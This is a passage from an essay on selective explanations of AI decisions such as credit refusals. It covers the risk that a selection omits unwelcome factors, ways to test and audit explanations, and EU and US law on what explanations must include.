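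Explanations could also be adapted to how much a user trusts the AI. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) builds on earlier findings that people tend to believe long, plausible explanations without examining them closely. It proposes showing supporting explanations when a user's trust is low, on the theory that a sceptical reader will examine them more critically and is less likely to over-rely on the AI. This seems more sensible than giving everyone the most convincing text available, although the system has to estimate trust correctly.

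### What a selection can hide

The most serious objection to selective explanations is that whoever selects the factors can leave out an unwelcome one. The bank in the earlier example could omit postcodes and still list ten factors that provably guaranteed the refusal. The music recommender experiment suggests that few readers would notice. The participant who complained about loudness had seen the same feature cited for song after song, but a loan applicant normally receives one explanation and has nothing to compare it with.

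The bank could answer this objection by stating what it has left out, as on the first screen suggested earlier. None of these experiments tested such a statement directly. The closest evidence is the warning about unusual apartments, which shows that one well-chosen sentence can redirect a reader's attention. Greying words out, as Lai and colleagues did, also leaves them visible to a suspicious reader. But a statement of omissions only helps if it is specific. An applicant would learn nothing about postcodes from "Other factors may apply", which is true of almost every decision.

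A system that personalises explanations by learning which factors someone considers relevant may also end up repeating that person's views. In Lai and colleagues' experiments, selection made people feel that they understood the AI better, even with the fixed set of reviews, where their decisions did not improve. They considered the AI more useful only when their own judgements had shaped the selection. Marusich and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Danry and others in which deceptive explanations could persuade people more than accurate ones. Personalisation does not always increase over-reliance, however. In the loan experiment, the chat about participants' own factors led to about as much over-reliance as the ordinary scripted chat.

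Developers can guard against flattering explanations by testing whether they help people predict the model, instead of asking whether people like them. There is some evidence that explanations can pass this test. Marusich and colleagues describe work by Martens and others which found that stories written by a language model greatly improved people's understanding of another model's reasoning, compared with raw SHAP scores. The two-feature apartment model also passed this test, but the people who predicted it best were still bad at correcting its largest error.

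A good test should therefore include cases that depend on what the explanation omits. Suppose the bank tells its rejected applicant only about debts and recent credit applications. If the applicant improves both to the approved applicant's level, the total rises to exactly 60, enough for approval. But if the applicant has also moved to a postcode worth one point instead of two, the total is 59 and the bank refuses. Someone who read only the short explanation would wrongly predict approval, while a reader of the full list could predict the refusal. Testing the explanation only on people who hadn't moved would not reveal this error.

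Interactive explanations let readers ask for more, but people rarely ask about something they don't suspect. They may also not read the explanations they already have. Participants in the music experiment seldom referred to the overview of the recommender, although half of those who did went on to describe part of the process correctly. In the loan experiment, participants who had a chat were required to look at two kinds of explanation before continuing, so the results don't show how much they would have asked on their own.

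For this reason, auditors have to do some of the checking, since they can see the full list and know what to look for. The researchers who found the flaw in the apartment model by reading its weights were doing an auditor's job. Auditing protects applicants only if the auditor has access to the real model and someone acts on the findings. Lai and colleagues leave open how regulators could prevent developers from deliberately misrepresenting a model through selective explanations.

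### What the law says must not be left out

European and American law both allow an explanation to be selective, within limits. The most detailed European ruling is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found the customer's finances too weak. When the customer asked why, the agency replied that it had given certain personal data equal weight. It also supplied a score that suggested very good credit, which contradicted the decision.

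An expert appointed by a court in Vienna wanted the agency to disclose the customer's data, the formula, the value it assigned to each factor and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores from the surrounding year, so the customer could check the calculation. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice how much of this the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires.

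The Court of Justice ruled that people subject to such a decision have a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. A company can't use the complexity of its system as an excuse, and it must enable people to understand which of their personal data it used. For a credit profile, the ruling suggests that a national court might accept an account of how different data would have changed the result, which is close to a contrastive explanation.

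The ruling does not require a company to give an applicant every detail, but the explanation must faithfully describe what the company did. The ruling also limits what the company can leave out. The bank in the earlier example could probably omit its arithmetic, but concealing its use of postcodes would be hard to reconcile with the ruling.

If a company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the regulator or the court, which decides how much the applicant may see. The Court of Justice rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access in such cases. This gives legal support to the idea that someone should be able to see more than the applicant does.

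The GDPR right applies to fully automated decisions. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that a person makes using the output of certain high-risk AI systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness. Anyone who believes that such a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the organisation that used the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Because the article requires only the "main elements", the explanation can be selective. The article applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

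Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. But in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. The postponement would cover the rule that determines which systems count as high-risk, but not Article 86 itself, so lawyers could dispute whether the right in Article 86 has any practical effect before the classification rule applies.

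American law is more specific about numbers. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles rejected applicants to the specific principal reasons for the decision. Its official commentary sets no fixed number but says that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. If a lender uses a scoring system, the reasons must be factors the system actually scored, and the lender may not leave out any principal reason, even if the applicant may not see how it relates to creditworthiness. In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed changes to Regulation B that concerned discrimination and special lending programmes, not the duty to give reasons.

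The commentary also suggests ways to choose the reasons. A lender can compare the applicant's score on each factor with the average among people who only just passed, or among all applicants, and report the largest shortfalls. If the approved applicant in the bank example were typical of the comparison group, the four reasons would be existing debts (6 points lower), recent credit applications (5), missed payments (4) and postcode (3). With a different comparison group, the size of the loan or the applicant's age might replace the postcode. The lender may choose between these methods, so it still has some influence over which reasons the applicant sees.
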